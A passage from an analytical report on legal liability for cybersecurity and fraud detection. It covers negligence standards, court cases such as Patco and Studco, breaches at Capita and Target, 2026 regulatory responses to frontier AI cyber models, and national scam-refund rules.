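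Critics of frameworks worry that compliance can replace judgement. A company may complete every item on a list without checking whether its detector monitors its most important database. The Sedona Conference calls California's list of 20 controls cumbersome and static, and Tschider, in *Locking Down Reasonable Cybersecurity Duty*, proposes a duty that depends on the risks of each situation. But with a list, an organisation knows in advance what is expected of it, and the court threw out the order against LabMD because it lacked that detail. A framework is probably most useful as a starting point, with a written explanation wherever the organisation does more or less than the framework recommends.

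### Why there are so few rulings

Courts have seldom applied any of these standards to a full set of facts. Some claims fail because the state recognises no duty to protect personal data. An Illinois appeals court took that view in 2010, and Georgia's supreme court appeared to do so in 2019. Pennsylvania's supreme court did recognise a duty in *Dittman v. University of Pittsburgh Medical Center* (2018), where employees alleged that their employer had stored their data without proper encryption or firewalls.

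The rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss stops other cases. *Dittman* allowed such a claim because the employer's duty did not come from a contract, but the court was deciding only whether the case could proceed. The Georgia judges in the litigation over the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, were also deciding only that. Equifax then settled with consumers, so no jury decided whether its security had been reasonable.

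California avoids part of this problem by statute. If an organisation's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes certain unencrypted personal information, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets each affected consumer claim $100 to $750 per incident, as Simon and colleagues explain. For a million consumers, that is $100 million to $750 million. This gives defendants a strong reason to settle, which again leaves the meaning of "reasonable" undecided.

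### The case of the missing radios

The main precedent for a duty to adopt new technology is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. Two barges sank in a storm, and the owners of their cargo sued. The tugs towing the barges had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. The court held the tugs' owner liable, even though radios were not yet standard on such boats. Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

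Hand found that there was no custom about radios, since some operators had them and some didn't, although lawyers often cite the case as one where following custom was no defence. He also thought that in most cases reasonable prudence is the same as common prudence. Still, later American courts have accepted the broader principle that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt "new and available devices".

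The radios were an unusually easy case because a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, anyone could buy one, and it would have prevented the loss. A claimant who wants to extend the precedent to AI should have to show much the same about a particular tool.

The difficulty with AI detection is reliability. In experiments by Canale and by Tsegai and colleagues, common ways of using language models for triage dismissed a large share of real attacks, while other designs did much better. A claim that the defendant "had no AI" is therefore too vague. The claimant needs to name a tool and show how it would have performed.

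Stronger evidence supports AI vulnerability scanning, in which a model searches software for flaws that an attacker could use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report by the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, found limited but broadly consistent evidence that these models can discover large numbers of flaws, many of them severe.

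In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through a programme of just over 40 major technology firms, so a company outside it could hardly have been negligent that month for not using the model. Many deployers write little software of their own. For them, better scanning by others mainly means more security updates to install, and less time to install them before attackers exploit the flaws.

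### How fast the threat moved

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, show how quickly attackers' tools improved in 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

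The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The network had no active defenders, so the test can't show whether an AI detector would have stopped the attack. But it shows that a skilled intrusion can now cost very little, which gives attackers a reason to go after targets that were once not worth the effort.

In the Hand formula, a greater threat raises P. Suppose AI-assisted attackers triple the yearly risk in the earlier example from 5% to 15%, and the less effective night shift still removes a fifth of it. The risk would fall from 15% to 12%, preventing $600,000 of expected harm, so the night shift, which the company could reasonably omit before, would now be worth its cost. But faster attacks may make the night shift less useful. If the intruders finish before a person can read the alert, and the risk falls only to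 14%, the company might do better to spend the money on automatic blocking.

### What regulators asked for in 2026

Financial regulators responded mainly by asking firms to fix software flaws faster. On 21 May 2026, NYDFS sent the firms it supervises two letters, one about AI models that find software flaws and the other about security when threats are unusually high. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026) write in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* that the letters create no new legal requirements but signal that the department expects concrete steps. The recommendations include updating risk assessments, handling vulnerabilities faster and possibly replacing outdated systems, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

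Some of the suggested measures go beyond the minimum in Part 500, and the law firm Alston & Bird stresses that whether they are suitable depends on each organisation's circumstances. The measures may still matter in enforcement. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* (2026) notes that NYDFS has cited earlier industry letters in settlements over Part 500 violations.

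In a joint statement, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, said that firms "should consider adopting automated and AI-enabled defences" to work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. They used firmer language about basic security, warning that firms which had underinvested in it would probably become more exposed. They added in a closing note that the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (Hopkins, 2026) describes the aim as recalibrating how firms already manage cyber risk.

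In May the European Central Bank told banks to fix their technology faster (Pape 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). US regulators had set no formal expectations by then. In September Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that bank boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that supervision should reflect a bank's size and complexity (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*).

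International bodies used more urgent language. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called it "essential" to adopt frontier models quickly to review code and fix flaws, though the bulletin gives its authors' views and sets no rules. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across the G20 countries, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). By December, European authorities faced calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action against poor patching by large technology companies, according to *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026). The complaint about patching matters because a bank can't install a repair that its supplier hasn't made.

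Such guidance lacks the force of law, so ignoring it would not create the presumption that follows from breaking a specific rule. But it affects what a defender could reasonably have known. A New York insurer that suffered an AI-assisted attack in January 2026 could plausibly say it had not foreseen the attack's speed. That claim would be less plausible after an attack in December, when the insurer would have had the department's letter for six months.

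### The lawyers' arguments

Simon and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, argue that AI tools may change what regulators and claimants regard as reasonable security. They expect regulators to ask whether companies have updated their testing and repairs, including by using AI on their own software, and think that repair cycles of weeks may no longer be enough. California claimants could cite a failure to adapt as direct evidence of unreasonable security. Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector* (2026) goes further and interprets the New York letters to mean that better AI in itself changes what counts as reasonable under existing law. Fisher Phillips' *6 Cybersecurity Steps You Should Take After Anthropic's Claude Mythos* warns that contract clauses promising "reasonable" patching may also be hard to enforce if they assume the old timetable.

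The opposing view is that the legal standard has not changed. Offit Kurman's *AI, Data Breaches, and an Old Lesson from the Law of Bailment* compares companies that hold data with warehouse owners. In *Claflin v. Meyer* (1878), a New York court explained that a warehouse owner was liable for the theft of a customer's goods only if the owner had failed to take the care that a prudent person would take of their own property. On this view, companies don't have to buy cutting-edge AI security tools immediately, because courts have never required perfection. Choi similarly concludes that AI developers need not adopt research that few practitioners use.

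The two sides are closer than they seem. Offit Kurman accepts that security that was reasonable five years ago may not be reasonable five years from now, and Simon and colleagues advise companies to look for uses of AI but don't say the law already requires it. Law firms also have an interest in persuading clients that they need advice, and the Skadden memorandum carries a notice that some states consider it advertising.

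A company could face criticism for having no AI scanner or for trusting one too much. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose AI scanner misses a critical flaw. It predicts that claimants will call the company's reliance on the scanner negligent, and that regulators will ask why the company delegated the work to a system it couldn't fully audit. Whether a company's security was reasonable, with or without a scanner, should depend on what it knew about the tool's performance and what other safeguards it kept.

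At present, a claimant would have a better case against a company that kept installing updates once a month after its regulator's warnings than against one that lacked an AI detector, because faster patching is an ordinary precaution that regulators have specifically asked for. The reasoning in *The T. J. Hooper* could extend to AI detection later, if the tools become so cheap and reliable that a court would fault a company for lacking them, as it faulted tug owners for lacking radios. For AI scanning, that reasoning probably applies first to large software companies, because they have the code, the staff and the easiest access to the models.

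### Small organisations

The same formula can give a small organisation a very different answer. Suppose a dental practice could buy an AI detection service for $12,000 a year, and a breach would do $500,000 of harm to the practice and its patients. If the service cut the yearly risk from 6% to 3%, it would prevent $15,000 of expected harm a year, so the practice ought to buy it. But if nobody there knew how to act on the service's warnings, and the risk fell only to 5%, the service would prevent $5,000. The practice would do better to spend the money on an outside technician who installs updates and checks the backups.

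Lack of money is a weak excuse under Sedona's test because the organisation's ability to afford a safeguard is not directly a factor. The loss of useful services does count as a burden, so a clinic could argue that a safeguard would force it to turn patients away. A company that collects personal data for a trivial purpose lacks that argument, and might have to adopt a safeguard even if the cost would put it out of business. Ohio's law is more lenient because it lists the organisation's resources among the factors.

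Lack of access can be a better excuse. Developers reserve some of their strongest cyber models for approved users, and a defender can't be at fault for lacking a tool that nobody would supply. The excuse is weaker if an adequate alternative was on sale to the public.

A small organisation can also record its decision with little effort. Offit Kurman expects judges and juries to treat a company more favourably if it documented its risks and choices before a breach than if it tries to justify them afterwards. For the dental practice, a page or two would be enough to record the price of the detection service, the reason for choosing the technician instead, and a date for reviewing the decision.

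## Is the defender at fault when the system raised the alarm and nobody acted?

The defender is usually at fault if the alarm was clear and there was time to act on it. A defender can argue that an attack was hard to spot if its system raised no alarm, but not if the system flagged the attack. The dispute then moves to who should have read the alarm, how soon, and how burdensome a response would have been. One large exception, in American law on business payments, protects some banks that never read their warnings.

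### Patco's unread risk scores

Lynch (2012) wrote the leading opinion, *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Patco, a small building company in Sanford, Maine, used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly for its weekly payroll. It made these payments on Fridays from computers in its office, and the largest had been $36,634.74. The bank's fraud software compared each login and payment with this pattern and scored its risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's scores usually fell between 10 and 214, and the software's vendor treated anything above 750 as high-risk.

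On 7 May 2009 someone logged in with a Patco employee's ID, password and answers to her security questions, and ordered a payment of $56,594 to people Patco had never paid. The bank had never seen the computer or the internet address before. The bank's software scored the payment 790 and listed reasons that included "Very high risk non-authenticated device". Nobody at the bank looked at the score, the money went out the next day, and five more payment orders followed.

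| Date of order (2009) | Amount | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $56,594.00 | 790 |
| 8 May | $115,620.26 | Not stated |
| 11 May | $99,068.00 | 720 |
| 12 May | $91,959.00 | 563 |
| 13 May | $113,647.00 | 785 |
| 14 May | $111,963.00 | Not stated |

The fraud came to light because some of the recipients' account numbers were invalid. The bank mailed notices of the returned payments to the home of one of Patco's principals, who received the first on the evening of 13 May. Patco phoned the bank the next morning. The thieves had ordered payments totaling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left Patco $345,444.43 short.

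Patco's main claim relied on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states adopt. Article 4A governs electronic transfers between banks and business customers, while consumer payments and scam refunds follow other rules. The bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. It can shift the loss to the customer if they had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives on offer, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available.

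A magistrate judge and a district judge had both found Ocean Bank's procedure reasonable. The First Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how the bank used its security questions. At first the software asked them only when a payment exceeded $100,000 or looked suspicious. In June 2008 the bank lowered the limit to $1, so customers had to type the answers every time they paid anyone. Malware that records keystrokes could then capture the answers during an ordinary payroll run. The change also made the risk scores useless, because a high score only triggered the questions, which every customer already had to answer.

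The bank could have reviewed high-scoring payments by hand or phoned the customer, but it did neither. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same product used manual reviews or some other extra safeguard. Ocean Bank had suffered at least two earlier frauds in which someone used a customer's correct passwords and answers. It started manual reviews later in 2009, after Patco's loss.

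Lynch stressed that the bank's "collective failures" made its procedure unreasonable, so the case doesn't establish that ignoring one score is enough to make a procedure unreasonable. The court upheld the dismissal of Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the duty of care. It also left open whether Patco had responsibilities of its own. The bank argued that Patco had scanned its computers before anyone copied the hard drives, destroying evidence of how the thieves got in.

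The scores suggest that the bank could have stopped the fraud with little effort. If it had held every Patco payment that scored above 500 until someone phoned the company, it would have caught all the fraudulent payments and, on the evidence in the case, no genuine ones. The figure of 500 is chosen in hindsight, but any threshold between 214, the highest genuine score, and 563, the lowest fraudulent one, would have had the same result, and the bank could have known about the 214 beforehand. The vendor's threshold of 750 would have missed the payments of 11 and 12 May, but a phone call about the first payment would probably have ended the fraud that day.

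### When the customer refused the safeguard

Two years later the Eighth Circuit ruled for a bank, on different facts, in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014). A virus had given a thief the login details of an employee at Choice, a Missouri company that holds money for the parties to property sales. The virus also let the thief imitate the employee's computer and so get past the bank's check for unfamiliar devices. In March 2010 the thief wired $440,000 to Cyprus.

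The bank had offered Choice "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment from a separate login. Choice declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009, after reading a warning about this kind of scam, it asked whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. The bank said it couldn't block only foreign transfers, and recommended dual control again. Choice refused again, saying that one employee was often alone in the office. Under Article 4A, a customer who turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to a riskier one takes on the risk, so Choice bore the loss.

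Choice also argued that a reasonable procedure must include a person who checks every payment for irregularities, but the court rejected this. The bank had roughly 400,000 customers with checking accounts and made tens of thousands of wire transfers for them, and a bank executive testified that reviewing each transfer would be impracticable. Choice's own transfers ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, and at least one was larger than the stolen sum.

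No score or warning had flagged the payment from Choice's account, whereas Ocean Bank's software had flagged Patco's payments within a day. A duty to review the few payments that software flags is much lighter than a duty to review every payment, and the court in *Choice Escrow* rejected only the duty to review every payment.

### A rule that can reward not looking

Software that raises an alarm does not help the victim if the law protects a bank from liability until somebody reads the warning. The Fourth Circuit considered this situation in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer and Wynn, 2025). In October 2018, Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received emails that seemed to come from its steel supplier and gave new bank details. It sent four payments totaling $558,868.71 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The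 account belonged to a longtime customer whom the scammers had deceived with a fake job.

For each deposit, the credit union's software recorded a warning that the name on the payment did not match the name on the account. The software produced hundreds to thousands of these warnings a day, for discrepancies as small as a missing initial. It did not send them to anyone, and staff did not routinely review them.

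After a trial, the district judge ordered the credit union to repay Studco, finding that reasonable routines would have exposed the mismatch between the name and the account number at the first deposit. The Fourth Circuit reversed. Article 4A lets the recipient's bank rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people, and the court held that an individual employee must actually know this. The bank has no duty to look for a mismatch, and therefore no duty to set up a routine for finding one.

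Niemeyer, writing for the majority, gave practical reasons for the rule. The US network for these payments handles over 33 billion transfers a year, and if every warning required a review, people would have to check a huge number of harmless discrepancies. Studco was also in a better position to prevent the fraud. The emails came from the wrong domain, and Studco could have phoned its supplier before sending half a million dollars to a new account.

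But the rule discourages banks from investigating. The law firm Katten titled its commentary on the Studco case *The More You Know Can Hurt You*. On 25 October 2018, the account holder tried to send money overseas and triggered a sanctions alert. The credit union's compliance manager investigated and looked at the account's history. In November, the credit union accepted two more of Studco's payments, worth over $150,000. In a separate opinion, Wynn thought the investigation could support a finding that an employee had learned of the mismatch by then. He still agreed that Studco should lose, because he thought it could recover only from its own bank. But on his reasoning, the investigation was the only thing that might have removed the credit union's protection.

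*Patco* and *Studco* are consistent because the two banks had different responsibilities. Patco sued its own bank, which had agreed to verify that payment orders came from Patco, while Studco sued the recipient's bank, with which it had no agreement.

AI could strengthen a bank's incentive to leave warnings unread. A bank could have a language model read every mismatch warning and pass only the serious ones to employees. Under *Studco*, the model's reading alone would probably not count as knowledge, since the court looked for an individual employee who knew. But once the model had alerted an employee, the bank could be liable for accepting later deposits. A bank that cared only about liability would therefore do better to leave the model off. No court has decided this point, and legislators could remove the incentive by basing liability on what a reasonable review would have found, at least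 for large payments where the name on the payment and the name on the account have nothing in common.

In most other areas, failing to read the alerts is a poor defence. Negligence depends on what a reasonable defender would have known, and the GDPR requires appropriate security whether or not anyone read them. Actual knowledge can still make a defendant's position worse. In the Manhattan vault case, the bank could allege gross negligence because the alarm companies had allegedly known for weeks that their equipment was faulty. A defender who reads a major alert and does nothing may therefore face a more serious accusation than one who never opened it, but both can be negligent.

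### Security alerts at Capita, Target and Equifax

The most detailed findings about an unanswered security alert are in the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Capita, a British outsourcing group whose work includes running pension schemes. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million under the UK GDPR.

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's detection software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. At about 08:50 its systems generated another alert because nobody had dealt with the first. At 12:21 the intruder logged in with an administrator's account. An analyst cut the computer off from the network at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the first alert, but by then the intruder had other ways in. The intruder began moving data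 out of the network on 29 March and took records on 6,656,037 people.

This timeline made causation, which is often hard to prove, fairly easy to assess. The ICO found that a response within an hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to one computer.

Capita objected that the one-hour target was an internal aspiration rather than a legal duty. If a company's own targets count against it, other companies may be tempted to set lax ones. The ICO reduced that problem by also checking the response times that 16 other monitoring services advertised for similar alerts. Those times ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

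Capita also said its software had stopped the malicious process automatically. The ICO noted that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned this, and that in any case the process had run long enough to download two more hacking tools. The £14 million fine covered more than the slow response. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita had also not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, a weakness flagged on at least three occasions. The ICO had originally proposed £45 million. Capita admitted the infringements in a settlement and agreed not to appeal, so no court tested the findings.

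The American retailer Target also had working alarms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based largely on press accounts, describes how thieves took details of some 40 million payment cards. Antivirus software detected malicious behaviour around 28 November 2013. From 30 November, a second product raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed the program that would send the data out. Target's security team did not react, and it had not allowed the product to delete the malware automatically. The thieves began sending the data out on 2 December. Target learned of the breach ten days later from the US Department of Justice.

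The Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says* quotes the committee's conclusion that acting on the alerts "could have stopped the exfiltration". Committee staff wrote the report before Target had finished its own forensic investigation, and it is not a finding of negligence. Still, it shows the limits of compliance as a defence, because an assessor had certified Target under the card industry's security standard that September.

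A congressional committee found that Equifax, the credit-reporting company, could not see data leaving during the 2017 attack because a digital certificate had been out of date for 19 months (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Monitoring devices need a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic. More than 300 certificates had expired, including 79 for monitoring important domains. Equifax disputed many of the committee's findings. If they are right, the company is in no better position than one that ignored an alert. Certificates carry an expiry date, so a calendar reminder could have prevented the lapse without any improvement in detecting attacks.

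### When overload is an excuse

Defenders often explain an unanswered alert by the volume of other alerts they had to handle. Capita told the ICO that it was dealing with far more alerts than normal. In March 2023, alerts had risen by 22% overall and high-priority alerts had doubled compared with the previous six months.

The ICO rejected the excuse because Capita had been slow to answer alerts in quiet months too. It answered 19% of high-priority alerts on time in January, 29% in February and 25% in March. It often had only one analyst on each shift, while a company its size would typically have three. Managers knew about the problem, since someone had made a case for more investment in September 2022 and the company had approved it in January.

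Capita could have added staff at modest cost. Keeping one extra analyst on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so going from one analyst per shift to three would have required about ten more. At an assumed £60,000 each, they would have cost about £600,000 a year, in a group with annual revenue of £2.4 billion. The ICO also pointed out that Capita more than doubled its analysts after the attack, so it could have afforded them before.

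However, a company can't always hire enough analysts to check every alert. The ICO cites studies suggesting that about 200 alerts a day require three to five analysts per shift. With three eight-hour shifts, that allows 22 to 36 minutes per alert. In Canale's 2026 simulation, simple detection rules raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Even at 22 minutes each, checking them all would take more than 200 analysts a day, so a company with that many false alarms has to improve its detection first.

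AI triage can reduce the load, but it also misses some attacks. Tsegai and colleagues used a scenario that produced about 312 alerts a day, which would need five to eight analysts per shift at the ICO's rate. Their best design forwarded less than a fifth of the alerts, which one or two analysts per shift could handle. A deployer would need to repeat the test on its own alerts before cutting staff.

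Overload is a good excuse when it was sudden and the defender handled alerts in a sensible order. Suppose an attacker sets off 5,000 decoy alerts at two in the morning, and the two analysts on duty start with the most serious. If the real intrusion looks minor and is still in the queue when the attacker takes the data, it is hard to say what the analysts should have done differently. The excuse fails if the queue has been that long for months, because the backlog is then the result of decisions about staffing and thresholds, and is evidence of fault. The Center for Internet Security's controls, which the ICO treated as a relevant standard, call for tuning alert thresholds at least monthly, so a defender with a permanent backlog should be able to show what it changed and when.

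It also matters how the missed alert was labelled. Capita's alert was in plain English, included the phrases "Threat Alert – High" and "Privilege Escalation", and identified the computer and the procedure to follow. 1st Advantage's warnings about Studco's payments identified the mismatch, but they were among the hundreds to thousands that its software produced each day for discrepancies of any size. A defender that lets its software mix serious alerts with so many trivial ones has a design problem that more analysts won't solve.

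### How fast, and how much to automate

None of these defenders needed to react at machine speed. The table shows how much time each had.

| Defender | First warning | Money or data left | How the defender found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean Bank | 7 May 2009 | From the next day | Patco phoned on 14 May |
| Target | About 28 November 2013 | From 2 December | The Justice Department told it on 12 December |
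| 1st Advantage | 4 October 2018 | Over the next month or so | Studco's president told it on 21 November |
| Capita | 22 March 2023 | From 29 March | Staff noticed suspicious activity on 28 March |

At Capita, the most important deadline came earlier, when the intruder obtained the administrator's account 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert. The ICO also quoted an older estimate from the security firm CrowdStrike that intruders took, on average, 1 hour and 58 minutes to move from the first computer to a second. A team that answers alerts within an hour would beat that average. If AI helps an intruder make that move in 20 minutes, that team could meet its target and still be too late. The defender then has to keep someone ready to act within minutes or let the software act alone.

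Regulators have begun to expect some automation. The ICO counted Capita's manual handling of alerts as part of its security failure, along with software that did not raise the alert to top priority when known attack tools appeared. Capita's monitoring team could not isolate a computer automatically, even though the vendor of its detection product advertised quarantine with a single click. These findings concern a large company that held sensitive data and sold monitoring to others, so a small firm could argue that they do not apply to it.

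The cost-benefit test from negligence law can help with the choice. Automatic containment is worth it for a given type of alert if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

The system should act alone if p, the chance that the alert is real, is above C ÷ (C + H). H is the harm prevented by acting at once rather than waiting for a person, and C is the harm caused by acting on a false alarm.

Suppose that wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $200 in lost work, and that isolating it immediately in a real attack prevents $50,000 of harm. Automatic isolation then saves money on average if more than about one alert in 250 is real. If the machine instead runs a retailer's tills, so that a wrongful shutdown costs $200,000 and immediate isolation prevents $1 million of harm, at least one alert in six would have to be real. If analysts could respond within five minutes, so that immediate isolation prevented only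 $100,000 of extra harm, at least two alerts in three would have to be real. Automatic isolation is therefore easier to justify when analysts are slower or attackers are faster.

C has to include harm to outsiders. Disconnecting a hospital's patient monitors could injure someone, so a hospital might reasonably leave that decision to a person, provided one is always available. Attackers can also deliberately trigger automatic containment to shut down a business. A deployer can limit that risk by capping how many machines the system may isolate without a person's approval.

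Many responses are narrower than a shutdown. A bank can hold a payment until it has phoned the customer, which for Patco would have meant, at worst, a late payroll. The bank also learns of a wrongful hold quickly because the customer complains, whereas nobody complains when a language model wrongly dismisses an alert, so that mistake may stay hidden for months. Letting software contain a suspected attack is therefore often easier to justify than letting it close an alert with no human check.

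After isolating one machine, a defender still needs a person to check how far the attack has spread, even at night or at weekends. When Capita isolated the first computer, the intruder already controlled an administrator's account, and the ICO could not establish whether anyone had made that check. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, changed its alerting after an intrusion so that it pages staff on any day of the week.

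## What does a bank owe when its fraud detection misses a scam?

A bank usually has to refund a payment that a thief makes from a consumer's account, however good its fraud detection was. If a scammer tricks the customer into making the payment, who bears the loss depends on the country. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most such losses on payments within the UK, even if the banks were not careless. In the United States, the customer usually bears the loss. Some other countries make the bank pay only if it failed in a duty. These rules protect consumers, and sometimes very small firms, and are separate from the American rules on business transfers that decided *Patco*.

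### Authorised and unauthorised payments

A payment is unauthorised if the customer did not consent to it, as when a thief logs in with a stolen password and sends the money. In an authorised scam, the customer sends the money because a scammer tricked them, for example by posing as the bank's fraud team and urging them to move their savings to a "safe account".

The law long protected only the victims of unauthorised payments. Leggatt (2023) explained why for the UK Supreme Court in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. Money in a current account belongs to the bank, which owes the customer the same amount. The bank can deduct a payment from that debt only if the customer authorised it, because the bank promised to follow the customer's instructions. This rule applies no matter how carefully the bank looked for fraud.

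In March 2018 Fiona Philipp and her husband lost £700,000, most of their life savings, to a man who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority. Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and asked it to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her each time to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she said yes. A police officer had already visited the couple to warn them of a fraud, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. When Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000, the payment failed because Barclays had since frozen her account after a warning from the police.

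Philipp argued that Barclays should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed her no such duty and had to carry out her instructions promptly because they were clear and genuine. Earlier cases had required banks to make enquiries when they had reason to suspect an agent, such as a company director, of stealing from the customer. Leggatt explained that those enquiries were meant to prevent payments the customer had not authorised. According to Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023), a bank owes a duty of care only when an instruction is unclear, its validity is in doubt, or it leaves the bank a choice about how to carry it out.

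Under the ruling, even if Barclays' software had flagged both payments as probable scams, the bank would have owed Mrs Philipp nothing for making them, unless their contract said otherwise. The court did let her take one claim to trial, about the bank's attempts to get the money back. She had reported the fraud on 27 March, and Barclays first tried to recall the payments on or after 31 May.

Leggatt thought Parliament should decide whether banks must refund scam victims. Legislators can consult widely, compare costs and set a financial limit, whereas a court has to work from existing legal principles. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed an Act requiring refunds.

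In the United States, Regulation E makes the same distinction for consumers. It covers debit cards, cash machines and most online payments, but generally not wire transfers. If a thief uses a stolen card, a customer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50, but one who reports it later can lose more. Carelessness, even writing the PIN on the card, doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss. But if a scammer persuades customers to send the money themselves, they have authorised the transfer and have no right to a refund under the regulation.

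The gap for wire transfers can hurt victims who authorised nothing. American Banker's *Europe may have an answer to U.S. wire transfer fraud questions* describes a lawsuit that New York's attorney general brought against Citibank in January 2024. According to the attorney general, a customer clicked on a link in a text message but gave no information. Someone then changed her password, signed her account up for online wires, tried and failed to send $39,999, and then sent $40,000, most of her savings. Citibank denied her claim and argued in court that the lawsuit defied settled law on who bears such losses.

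### What triggers a refund under the newer rules

Before October 2024, UK refunds for authorised scams depended on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study that the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that in 2023 members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while most other firms refunded 17%. (APP stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a payment that the customer sends.)

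The mandatory rules apply even if the bank's fraud detection was careful. The victim's bank normally has to refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000, and can deduct up to £100. The recipient's bank then pays half of the refund. The victim's bank can refuse if the customer was too careless, for example in ignoring a specific warning. Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) describes this as an exception for gross negligence by the customer. The exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers whose circumstances made it hard for them to protect themselves.

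The rules leave out international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Mrs Philipp would still have no right to a refund, because her money went abroad.

Singapore assigns scam losses according to whether the bank and the telecoms company met a list of duties. In a parliamentary reply printed in the Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government's Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023), a minister explained that a bank that fails in any of its duties compensates the victim in full. If the bank met its duties and the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, neither pays, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Shared Responsibility Framework for identifying scams*.

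Singapore's regulators added one of those duties, real-time fraud surveillance, after a public consultation. It applies to accounts holding at least S$50,000. If someone rapidly drains more than half the balance, the bank has to block the transactions or hold them for at least 24 hours. A bank that let a thief rapidly take S$35,000 from an account holding S$60,000 would have to compensate the victim. The duty would not apply to an account holding S$40,000, even if the thief emptied it.

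The framework also covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, according to the *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) by IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator. That excludes most scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of reported cases in the first half of 2026.

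Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, is closer to ordinary negligence. It requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that did not take those steps, but a missed scam does not automatically lead to a refund. The duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it, and the government planned to begin with banks, telecoms companies and some online platforms.

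The EU's Payment Services Regulation combines automatic refunds with liability for poor defences. The original proposal, as American Banker reported, would refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank, unless they were grossly negligent, for example by falling for the same scheme twice. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on a version that keeps this refund and also makes banks bear fraud losses if they lacked proper prevention measures. Banks will have a transition period before the rules apply.

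| Rules | Do they cover payments the customer made? | When does the bank pay? |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | No | When someone else made the payment without authority |
| UK, since October 2024 | Yes, within the UK | Regardless of the bank's fault, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| Singapore | No | When it breached a listed duty |
| Australia | Yes | When it breached a duty, such as taking reasonable steps to detect scams |
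| EU, as agreed in November 2025 | Yes, if the scammer posed as the bank | Regardless of the bank's fault, unless the customer was grossly negligent; also when it lacked proper prevention measures |

### How sharing the loss changes the threshold

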